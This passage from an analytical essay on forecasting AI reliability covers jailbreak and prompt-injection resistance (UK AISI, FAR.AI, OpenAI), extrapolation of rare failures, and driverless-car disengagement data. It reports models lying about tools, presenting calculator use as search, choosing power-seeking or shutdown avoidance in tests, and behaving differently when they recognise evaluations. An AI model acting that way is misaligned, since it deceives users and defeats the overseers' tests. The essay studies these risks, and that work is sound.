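The later results don't follow that line. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, so GPT-5.5 came out at least nearly six months after the harder of the two models. Extending the line gives more than 200 hours for GPT-5.5, but UK AISI needed only six.

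However, the six hours for GPT-5.5 were for cybersecurity, which developers had defended less well than biology. Xander Davies, whose team at UK AISI does this testing, said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Six hours looks like no improvement compared with the seven hours for biology, but like a 36-fold improvement compared with the ten minutes. Without an earlier time for cybersecurity itself, a forecaster can't tell which comparison is closer to the truth.

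Luck also affects how long a single search takes. Suppose an expert has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of searching, like the constant hazard rate in Ord's model of agent failures. If two models were equally hard to break on average, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first in one case out of 41, so luck alone is unlikely to explain UK AISI's result. But the 90% interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 2 to 760, which corresponds to doubling times from almost six months down to 19 days.

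Even this calculation is too generous, because the two times measure different activities. The expert who broke the first model in ten minutes found and used an attack that somebody else had already invented, while the seven hours for the second model include inventing the attack. Once an attack is public, the next attacker may need only minutes, unless the developer has blocked it. Expert time therefore measures the first attacker's effort and is a poor guide to how much effort later attackers need.

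### Developers, kinds of request and open weights

UK AISI warns that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and requests a tester chooses. The table shows AISI's comparison of two models alongside two other comparisons from Davies's talk.

| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
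| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours | about 10 |

If the effort attackers need doubles every 34 days, a tenfold difference between developers equals nearly four months of progress, and a 30-fold difference between kinds of request equals five and a half months. Switching developers within a data series, or switching from biology to cybersecurity requests, could therefore create or hide most of the trend.

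Biology is easier to defend partly because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for the most dangerous information, whereas cybersecurity staff need much of the same help as criminals. On deliberately difficult test conversations, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases. The two test sets may not be equally hard, but the gap is in the direction that UK AISI's results would suggest.

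FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares developers by the estimated dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for their models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, broke known jailbreaks into common components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost estimates assume an attacker with the same tools.

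| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | over $14,000, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | over $14,000, none found |

The costs of attacking the most and least resistant models differ by a factor of more than 240, although FAR.AI tested them under the same conditions. An average of the four costs would help little in forecasting misuse, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. FAR.AI argues that public safety depends largely on the weakest model an attacker can reach. But a company choosing an agent for its own staff needs to know only how well that agent resists attack.

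Attackers need the least effort against open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and alter a copy. UK AISI found that attackers can, with little effort, remove an open model's trained refusals and switch off any monitoring program that comes with it. The developer can't repair copies that other people already have. Early evidence suggests that leaving harmful material out of the training data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, but researchers don't yet know how precisely this works in practice.

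Good safeguards on closed models can keep a dangerous ability from attackers only until open models have it too. According to outside estimates that UK AISI cited in 2025, open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a closed model that nobody can jailbreak delays wide access to a dangerous ability by four to eight months. UK AISI considers such a delay useful because it gives governments and companies time to prepare. A forecaster who wants to know when criminals will have the ability should look mainly at the progress of open models.

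### The same model against different attackers

FAR.AI and UK AISI both tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Six hours of an expert's time at $200 an hour would cost $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's figure.

The two results are compatible because the attackers were very different. FAR.AI's headline costs assume someone who puts in little effort and relies on its toolkit, and FAR.AI held back some attacks. For some models, it found that an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. UK AISI used experts, and OpenAI gave them information that a criminal would not have. They knew the exact wording of the rules, could read the monitoring program's reasoning and saw immediately whether it had flagged a message. UK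 AISI also tested before release, and OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks of Sol, using more than 700,000 GPU hours. It measured success on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, so an attack counted only if the model could still do the work. With no blocking, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best one. With the first version of the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% with the jailbreak, and after OpenAI improved the safeguards, it solved 0%.

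Even at an assumed $1 an hour, that search cost $700,000. The 0% result means the improved safeguards stopped the best attack the search had found. It does not measure how often an attacker who looks for another attack would succeed, and UK AISI's experts kept finding others. Language-model defences have repeatedly lost most of their reported strength when stronger attackers tested them.

Attackers are also improving. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool can reduce the expert time needed to jailbreak a model whose safeguards haven't changed. Every time defences have improved, Davies has seen attackers respond with more sophisticated methods, and he thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem.

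The time experts take to break successive models depends on both the strength of the defences and the skill of the attackers. If a model takes seven hours to break in one year and its successor takes seven hours in the next, the defences may or may not have improved. They have become seven times as strong if testers could now break the old model in one hour, but no stronger if testers would still need seven. To find out which is true, testers would have to attack the old model again with their new methods, just as RobustBench lowers old scores when someone finds a better attack.

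Comparisons of testers' times also need to account for access. OpenAI described the information it gave outside testers of GPT-5.6 as unprecedented, so a shorter time for GPT-5.6 than for GPT-5.5 would not show that its safeguards were weaker. OpenAI can also suspend accounts after repeated suspicious requests, and the testers' times don't include the work real attackers would need to do to avoid this.

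### The number of attempts

An attacker can partly make up for a lack of expertise by trying repeatedly, but how much this helps depends on how the agent's weaknesses are spread across harmful actions. The next table gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds against each of three invented agents, assuming repeated attempts at the same action are independent. All three agents have a 1% attack success rate on single attempts, averaged over the harmful actions an attacker might want.

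| Where the agent is weak | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action has a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| A tenth of the actions have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 7% | 10% |
| One action in 100 always works, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The owner of the third agent could stop these attacks by blocking the one action that always works, but the owner of the first has no single weakness to fix. If a tester reports only the 1%, the owner can't tell which agent they have.

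Current system cards report attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Gray Swan, which develops automated attack tools, tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 prompt injections selected from the attacks it had collected in early 2026. The injections were meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise computer systems or make unauthorised payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

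These two figures are consistent with a wide range of success rates for a more persistent attacker. If every harmful action is equally easy to trigger and the attempts are independent, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once 45% of the time against Astra and 88% against Sol. If attackers can always trigger some actions within 15 attempts and can never trigger the others, the rates would stay at 8.5% and 27%. The true rates are probably in between. Extrapolating to thousands or millions of attempts requires further assumptions, which the next section examines.

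Gray Swan's attacks also predate Astra's release by several months, so presumably nobody designed them to beat Astra. An attacker who could study its replies and adjust might do better in 15 attempts than the benchmark suggests.

### Why system cards don't form a series

On OpenAI's own prompt-injection test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or by a factor of 18, compared with a factor of three on Gray Swan's test.

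Part of the difference comes from the units, since OpenAI counts single queries and Gray Swan's figures are for 15 attempts, but a difference remains after converting them. If every query were equally likely to succeed, OpenAI's rates would imply a 44% chance of success within 15 attempts against the older model and 3% against Astra. Gray Swan's figures are 27.0% and 8.5%. OpenAI's test was apparently harder than Gray Swan's for the older model and easier for Astra.

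A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra to resist its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and then used GPT-Red in the test. That training would improve Astra's results against GPT-Red more than against other attackers. Gray Swan's result is therefore the better estimate of how Astra would do against unfamiliar attacks, although it comes from one collection.

The choice of attacks can favour a new model even without such training. Suppose two models are each vulnerable to a random 1% of all attacks, drawn independently for each model. If a tester collects attacks that work on the older model and tries them on both, the older model will resist none of them and the newer one will resist 99%, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI notes that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one of its jailbreak tests were expected, because it had built the test from prompts designed to beat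 earlier models.

The same effect may partly explain a result in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, where Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI has fairer evidence from another test, in which automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. It had not used these attackers in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. The test gives the attacker a fixed number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them, so the score is a kind of pass^k measured against an attacker.

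Tests also change from one card to the next. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its main jailbreak benchmark with a harder one. GPT-5.5's card reported how well the model resisted known prompt injections in connected services, but Astra's card leaves that test out because recent models had scored close to perfect. These changes make sense for a developer looking for remaining weaknesses, but forecasters lose the series just as scores approach the levels that matter for deployment.

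Some scores measure the model alone, and others measure the whole product. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the monitoring programs that protect the public version, while Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on. OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions, so copying each model's score from the card published at its launch would not give a consistent series.

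Finally, a model can resist more attacks by refusing more requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.4 gave a safe response to 96.1% of the most dangerous requests but refused about 30% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response to 94.3% of the most dangerous requests and refused only about 1% of the harmless ones. Someone who tracked only the safe-response rate would conclude that OpenAI's safeguards had become worse. That rate fell by less than two points, and the model became much more useful in exchange.

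### Whether capability predicts resistance

When Davies began this work, some people expected jailbreaks to become harder as models became more intelligent, because a smarter model would understand what an attacker was trying to do and decline to help. If that were right, forecasters could predict attack resistance from ordinary benchmark scores, and measuring it separately would add little.

UK AISI and Gray Swan tested the idea with data from a 2025 public competition in which people attacked AI agents in many situations. UK AISI calculated how often a selection of these attacks succeeded against each model, and compared the success rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

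GPQA scores explain about 10% of the variance in robustness (R² = 0.097), but knowing a model's score reduces the typical error in predicting its robustness by only about 5%. Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability, and a broader one might predict robustness better. But the differences between models in this comparison were much smaller than the 40-fold difference in expert time. Davies attributes that 40-fold difference to targeted investment by the developers.

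Ren and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Safetywashing* that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A forecaster who already has a model's ordinary scores learns little from such benchmarks. Resistance to skilled attackers seems less closely tied to general capability, just as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had little to do with accuracy on unaltered photographs.

Greater capability can even help the attacker. UK AISI notes that companies often use a smaller, weaker model to monitor the main model's conversations. If the main model improves and the monitor doesn't, an attacker may be able to communicate with the main model in ways the monitor can't interpret. The GPT-5.6 biology scores also show that a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable than its predecessor at refusing dangerous requests.

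Capability and resistance may still rise together over time. Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released and, by OpenAI's tests, the most robust. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement in robustness, which fits Davies's explanation. A company like OpenAI spends more on safeguards as its models become more dangerous, so capability and resistance would correlate strongly across its models. The correlation would disappear for a developer that built an equally capable model but spent little on protecting it. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defence that another company already uses.

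If investment is the main cause, forecasting attack resistance largely means forecasting what companies will choose to do. Laws, competition and public incidents could quickly change those choices in either direction, and a curve fitted to how long experts took in past attacks doesn't account for these factors.

### Agents that read web pages and email

Someone who wants to jailbreak a chatbot usually needs an account, which the company can close. A prompt injection can reach an agent through any web page or message it reads, and the attacker may never deal with the agent's developer. The number of injection attempts depends on how much untrusted material agents read and how much of it is hostile.

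Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each reads one hostile message a week. At the attack success rates in OpenAI's test, about 380 attacks a week would succeed against the previous model and about 21 against Astra. Most real attacks are probably cruder than those in the test, so the actual numbers should be lower. But the agents are copies of the same model, so a message that fools one will probably fool many, and the company might see no successful attacks for months and then hundreds in a day.

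Whether 21 successes a week are acceptable depends on what the agents are allowed to do. If a successful attack only spoils a summary and costs $50 to fix, the weekly loss is about $1,000. If it sends a $10,000 payment, the weekly loss is $210,000. To reduce that loss to about $1,000, the company would need an attack success rate 200 times lower than Astra's, or about 0.001%. By the rule of three, testers would need roughly 300,000 independent attacks without a success to support a claim of that rate.

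It is usually easier to restrict what an agent can do. OpenAI tells its agents to get the user's approval before certain consequential actions, such as purchases. In tests with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, this rule lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Those tests did not measure prompt injection specifically, but an approval step also gives the user a chance to stop a payment that an attacker has requested. The step helps only if users read what they approve, and it reduces the time saved by using an agent.

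Neither OpenAI nor UK AISI treats resistance to every attack as a realistic condition for release. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models" and says some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model. It aims to make them hard to find, and adds account bans, continued testing after release and special access rules for the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity work. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though UK AISI expected testers to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported.

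An agent is therefore ready for such a release when attacking it takes enough effort, and how much is enough depends on the attacker. Seven hours of expert work might discourage a curious teenager but not a criminal group that expects to steal millions. The same safeguards could be adequate for an agent that summarises public web pages but not for one that can read confidential email and send money. To predict when companies can safely let agents handle email and payments without supervision, a forecaster would need the attack success rate for that job against attackers who adapt, and the likely loss from each successful attack. The published expert times and 15-attempt rates provide only part of the information needed to estimate that success rate, and they don't measure losses.

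## Predicting rare failures from small tests

Some failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test but common enough to matter once a model is in wide use. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of producing at least one such answer. If the public sends 100 million queries a day, the model will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries, so if use grows tenfold, the developer has to cut the rate to a tenth to keep the number of failures constant.

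If a model answers 10,000 test queries without a failure, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At 100 million queries a day, that would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure.

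### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A chatbot's answers to the same query vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer once may still get a harmful one in the next thousand tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by repeating the query many times and counting the harmful answers. For one exact answer, the tester can instead calculate the probability from those the model assigns to each successive piece of its text.

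The tester then ranks the test queries by elicitation probability, keeps the ten highest, and converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. The next step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in large samples. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, which implies that high scores lie close to a straight line,

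ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores. Among n queries, about one should score above the level that a share 1/n of all queries exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives that level,

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting Q(n) back with p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))) gives the forecast elicitation probability of the worst of n queries. The argument for the Gumbel type relies partly on an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the experiments support the method better than the theory does.

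The same line yields two other forecasts. One is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad answer when users send n queries once each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries. The worst 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the single worst query has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Asking each query only once would almost certainly produce no failures. A line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4, though a real fit would use ten points.

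| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% | forecast |

If the line held for all queries, not only the highest-scoring ones, the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would be about 50%, even though the worst query would cause a failure only 2% of the time. Most of that risk would come from hundreds or thousands of queries with much lower probabilities. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous.

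### How accurate the extrapolations were

The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team then measured how likely four models were to give a particular harmful answer to a query. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, which had not been trained as an assistant. The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict the highest likelihood among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

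A second set of experiments tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The team used multiple-choice questions and about 100,000 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model.

The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, so ordinary queries largely determine its forecast of the extremes. The table shows the factor by which each method's forecasts were typically off, calculated as 10 raised to the average error in the base-10 logarithm.

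| What the team forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: worst query | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous substances: aggregate risk | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 12,500 |

The Gumbel method was better on every row, but a 47-fold error could still be the difference between two failures a day and 94. The errors were also uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 100 on average. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%, and an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

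The errors for misaligned choices were small partly because some system prompts in the test had already made the bad choice likely, which made prediction easier. When no prompt in the test had made the bad choice at least 50% likely, the typical errors were 1.5-fold for the Gumbel method and 1.9-fold for the baseline.

The probability of one exact answer is easy to calculate, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. The team therefore ran a smaller experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times, and counted any answer containing a key term as harmful. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing a harmful answer but the worst query in use did, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four.

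In these experiments, the forecast covered at most 900 times as many queries as the test. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects 100 million a day has to extrapolate by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues argue that this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic chart. However, when they used the method to decide which of two models should generate attacks, it tended to overestimate the risk, and by more the further they extrapolated.

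Repeated sampling also requires many samples when the probabilities are tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed with importance sampling. The researchers take answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers far more often, and weight each answer by how much less likely the real model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 20% of the time and the real model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. The researchers can estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably contain no harmful answers.

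*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities, so nine steps that each have a one in ten chance give one in a billion. Such methods could provide better estimates of elicitation probabilities for individual queries, but a developer would still have to extrapolate to untested queries.

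### What can break the extrapolation

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated user queries from the same collection, so the two sets matched by design. A developer cannot be sure that its test queries match what users will send. If the test consists of English questions and a tenth of users write in languages in which the model's safety training works less well, the fitted line does not represent the full user population. A larger test with the same bias would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

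The tail may also change shape beyond the range of the test. Suppose one user in 50,000 in the invented example pastes in a certain kind of corrupted file, and the model then fails 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including such a file. If the test doesn't include one, the developer forecasts a worst failure probability of 2.1% among 100,000 queries, but on average two of those queries will contain the file. No analysis of the ten highest test scores could reveal this risk, because those scores come from a different cause of failure.

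Ten points is a small sample, even when the tail is stable. When the team averaged forecasts of the share of dangerous queries over many randomly chosen test sets, the typical error fell from 6-fold to 2.4-fold. Much of the error therefore came from which queries happened to be in the test, and a developer with only one small test set can't reduce that error by averaging.

The method also assumes that users don't learn from the model's answers, but attackers refine whatever nearly worked and try it again. The forecast is therefore better suited to accidental failures and unskilled misuse than to determined attacks.

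### Forecasts checked against real use

Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with synthetic queries. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, made the comparison with real user queries. The team took users' conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed the last answer and had a new model write another. An AI grader then counted 20 kinds of bad behaviour in the new answers. After the new model's release, the team applied the same grader to its real conversations. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

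This approach doesn't need extreme value theory because it uses enough conversations to count failures directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The next table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, including the worst, as failures per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of forecast |
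|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04-fold |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4-fold |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5-fold |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. It was forecast to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

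On average, the simulation was no more accurate than a forecast that each failure rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Many rates hardly changed, and for those the no-change forecast was hard to beat. The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need forecasts for behaviours whose rates change this much, but they can't know in advance which ones those will be.

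OpenAI's usual safety tests predicted changes less accurately than the simulation. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the tests predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would, compared with 12 of 13 for the simulation. The tests consist of difficult prompts, many of which caused earlier models to fail, and OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the error rates on them are not representative of average use.

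The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts in March, before the model came out. It then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published results use the second set. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rerun its own real conversations. Any difference from the observed rates had to come from the simulation, for example because software or web tools worked differently than in the public product. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked between releases mattered less than the team had expected.

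Older conversations are a harder test of the assumption that test queries resemble real ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 contributed by volunteers. The forecasts were still within about a factor of three on average. But for the six behaviours most closely tied to work by agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. People rarely gave chatbots that kind of work then.

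Simulating agents is difficult even with recent data, because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. When this model could consult the original files and past tool responses, an AI judge could no longer distinguish simulated runs from real ones. The team used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent inside OpenAI, but did not report how those forecasts compared with its later behavior.

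Counting failures directly also doesn't work when they are too rare. In these experiments, OpenAI could not expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would happen almost 500 times a day. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For such events, a developer still needs to extrapolate or deliberately try to cause the failure, and the OpenAI results don't show how accurate an extrapolation would be.

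### When a model recognises a test

A forecast also fails if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. This is possible because current models can often recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% from real conversations and 5.1% from simulated ones. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

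Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 queries in ordinary use but once in a million when it recognises a test. Testers will then measure elicitation probabilities that are far too low, and any forecast based on them will be too low as well. According to the AI publication Transformer, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence either way, because the model so often recognised the tests.

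Tests can also make agents look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving its results in opposite directions. The gap between test and real behavior was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

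A tester therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the clues that a model is being tested. That is a strong reason to prefer this method when a developer has the data, but outside testers rarely have it.

### The same model at greater scale, and the next model

Jones and colleagues forecast how the risk from one fixed model grows with the number of queries. Time affects the forecast only because queries accumulate. A developer could use their method to decide how widely to release a finished model, or to monitor it in use and estimate how long it can run before a serious failure becomes likely. OpenAI's simulation compares one model with its successor, but nobody can run the simulation until the successor exists.

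Forecasting the reliability of a model that hasn't been built yet requires a trend across models. The rates observed in OpenAI's study, again per 100,000 answers, suggest that this is difficult.

| Forbidden content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
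| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

The study gives such rates for nine kinds of forbidden content. Three of the rates moved in the same direction at every release, and the other six reversed at least once. A forecaster who extended the fall in hateful content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 would have predicted a rate of about 8 for GPT-5.4, a fifth of the actual figure. The simulation correctly predicted a rise, but only to 25.

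Six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5, so these failures did not generally decline over seven months of new models. This is weak evidence about the models themselves, because users and system prompts changed too. The typical rate also varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. To separate these effects, a forecaster would need failure rates for many successive models on the same queries. Jones and colleagues' elicitation probabilities could provide such a series, even for failures too rare to count, but their published measurements cover only a few Claude models from 2024.

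## Driverless cars: miles between failures and the date of deployment

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California had to report a failure rate every year, from the first reports in January 2016 to the last in February 2026. During that decade, Waymo (which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project) and Cruise (owned by General Motors) started carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. A forecaster can therefore check whether the failure rates would have helped predict when driverless service began.

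### What California counted

A disengagement is a switch from self-driving to manual control. California required companies to report one when the car detected a failure in its technology, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Miles per disengagement is the number of miles driven in self-driving mode divided by the number of reported disengagements.

The companies themselves judged which takeovers were needed for safety. According to Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, but the company reported only 124 disengagements. After a takeover, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, and used the result to judge whether the event mattered for safety.

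Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) points out that other companies reported different things. Even California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has described its rule in two ways. Waymo's filing quotes the DMV as wanting to keep routine disengagements out of the reports. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules adopted in 2026, describes the old requirement as covering routine and precautionary takeovers.

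Disengagement rates varied widely in the first reports. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* lists 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles for Mercedes-Benz, or one every 1.4 miles, and 341 in 424,331 miles for Google, or one every 1,244 miles. Tesla reported no disengagements and gave no mileage.

### The record from 2015 to 2025

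| Reporting year (to November) | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | |
| 2016 | 5,128 | |
| 2017 | 5,595 | |
| 2018 | 11,017 | |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | |
| 2025 | 19,234 | |

The fourfold gain in 2016 came almost entirely from a drop in failures that the car detected itself, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading. These fell by 89% per mile. Takeovers that the driver started for safety fell by only 19%, from one every 6,150 miles to about one every 7,600. A forecaster estimating when the car could do without a driver's judgement should have given more weight to the smaller drop in driver takeovers.

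Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved its disengagement rate in 2018. A year later, Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reported that the leading companies were questioning the value of the data. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, saw the dispute as a reminder that there were few other ways to measure progress.

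Waymo and Cruise had nearly equal miles per disengagement in 2019 and again in 2020, the year covered by *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). In 2021 Waymo nearly quadrupled its testing to 2.3 million miles and reported 292 disengagements, according to dot.LA, so its miles per disengagement fell by almost three quarters, to about 7,900. Waymo's 2020 figure came from only about 20 disengagements, but its 95% interval is roughly 20,000 to 50,000 miles, so bad luck can't explain the fall. A more likely cause is harder driving, since Waymo was preparing for the San Francisco service it opened in 2022.

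Deployment also removed Waymo's most established driving from the disengagement data. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that companies did not have to report disengagements on trips made under a deployment permit, so the later figures cover only cars still in testing. The DMV also warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

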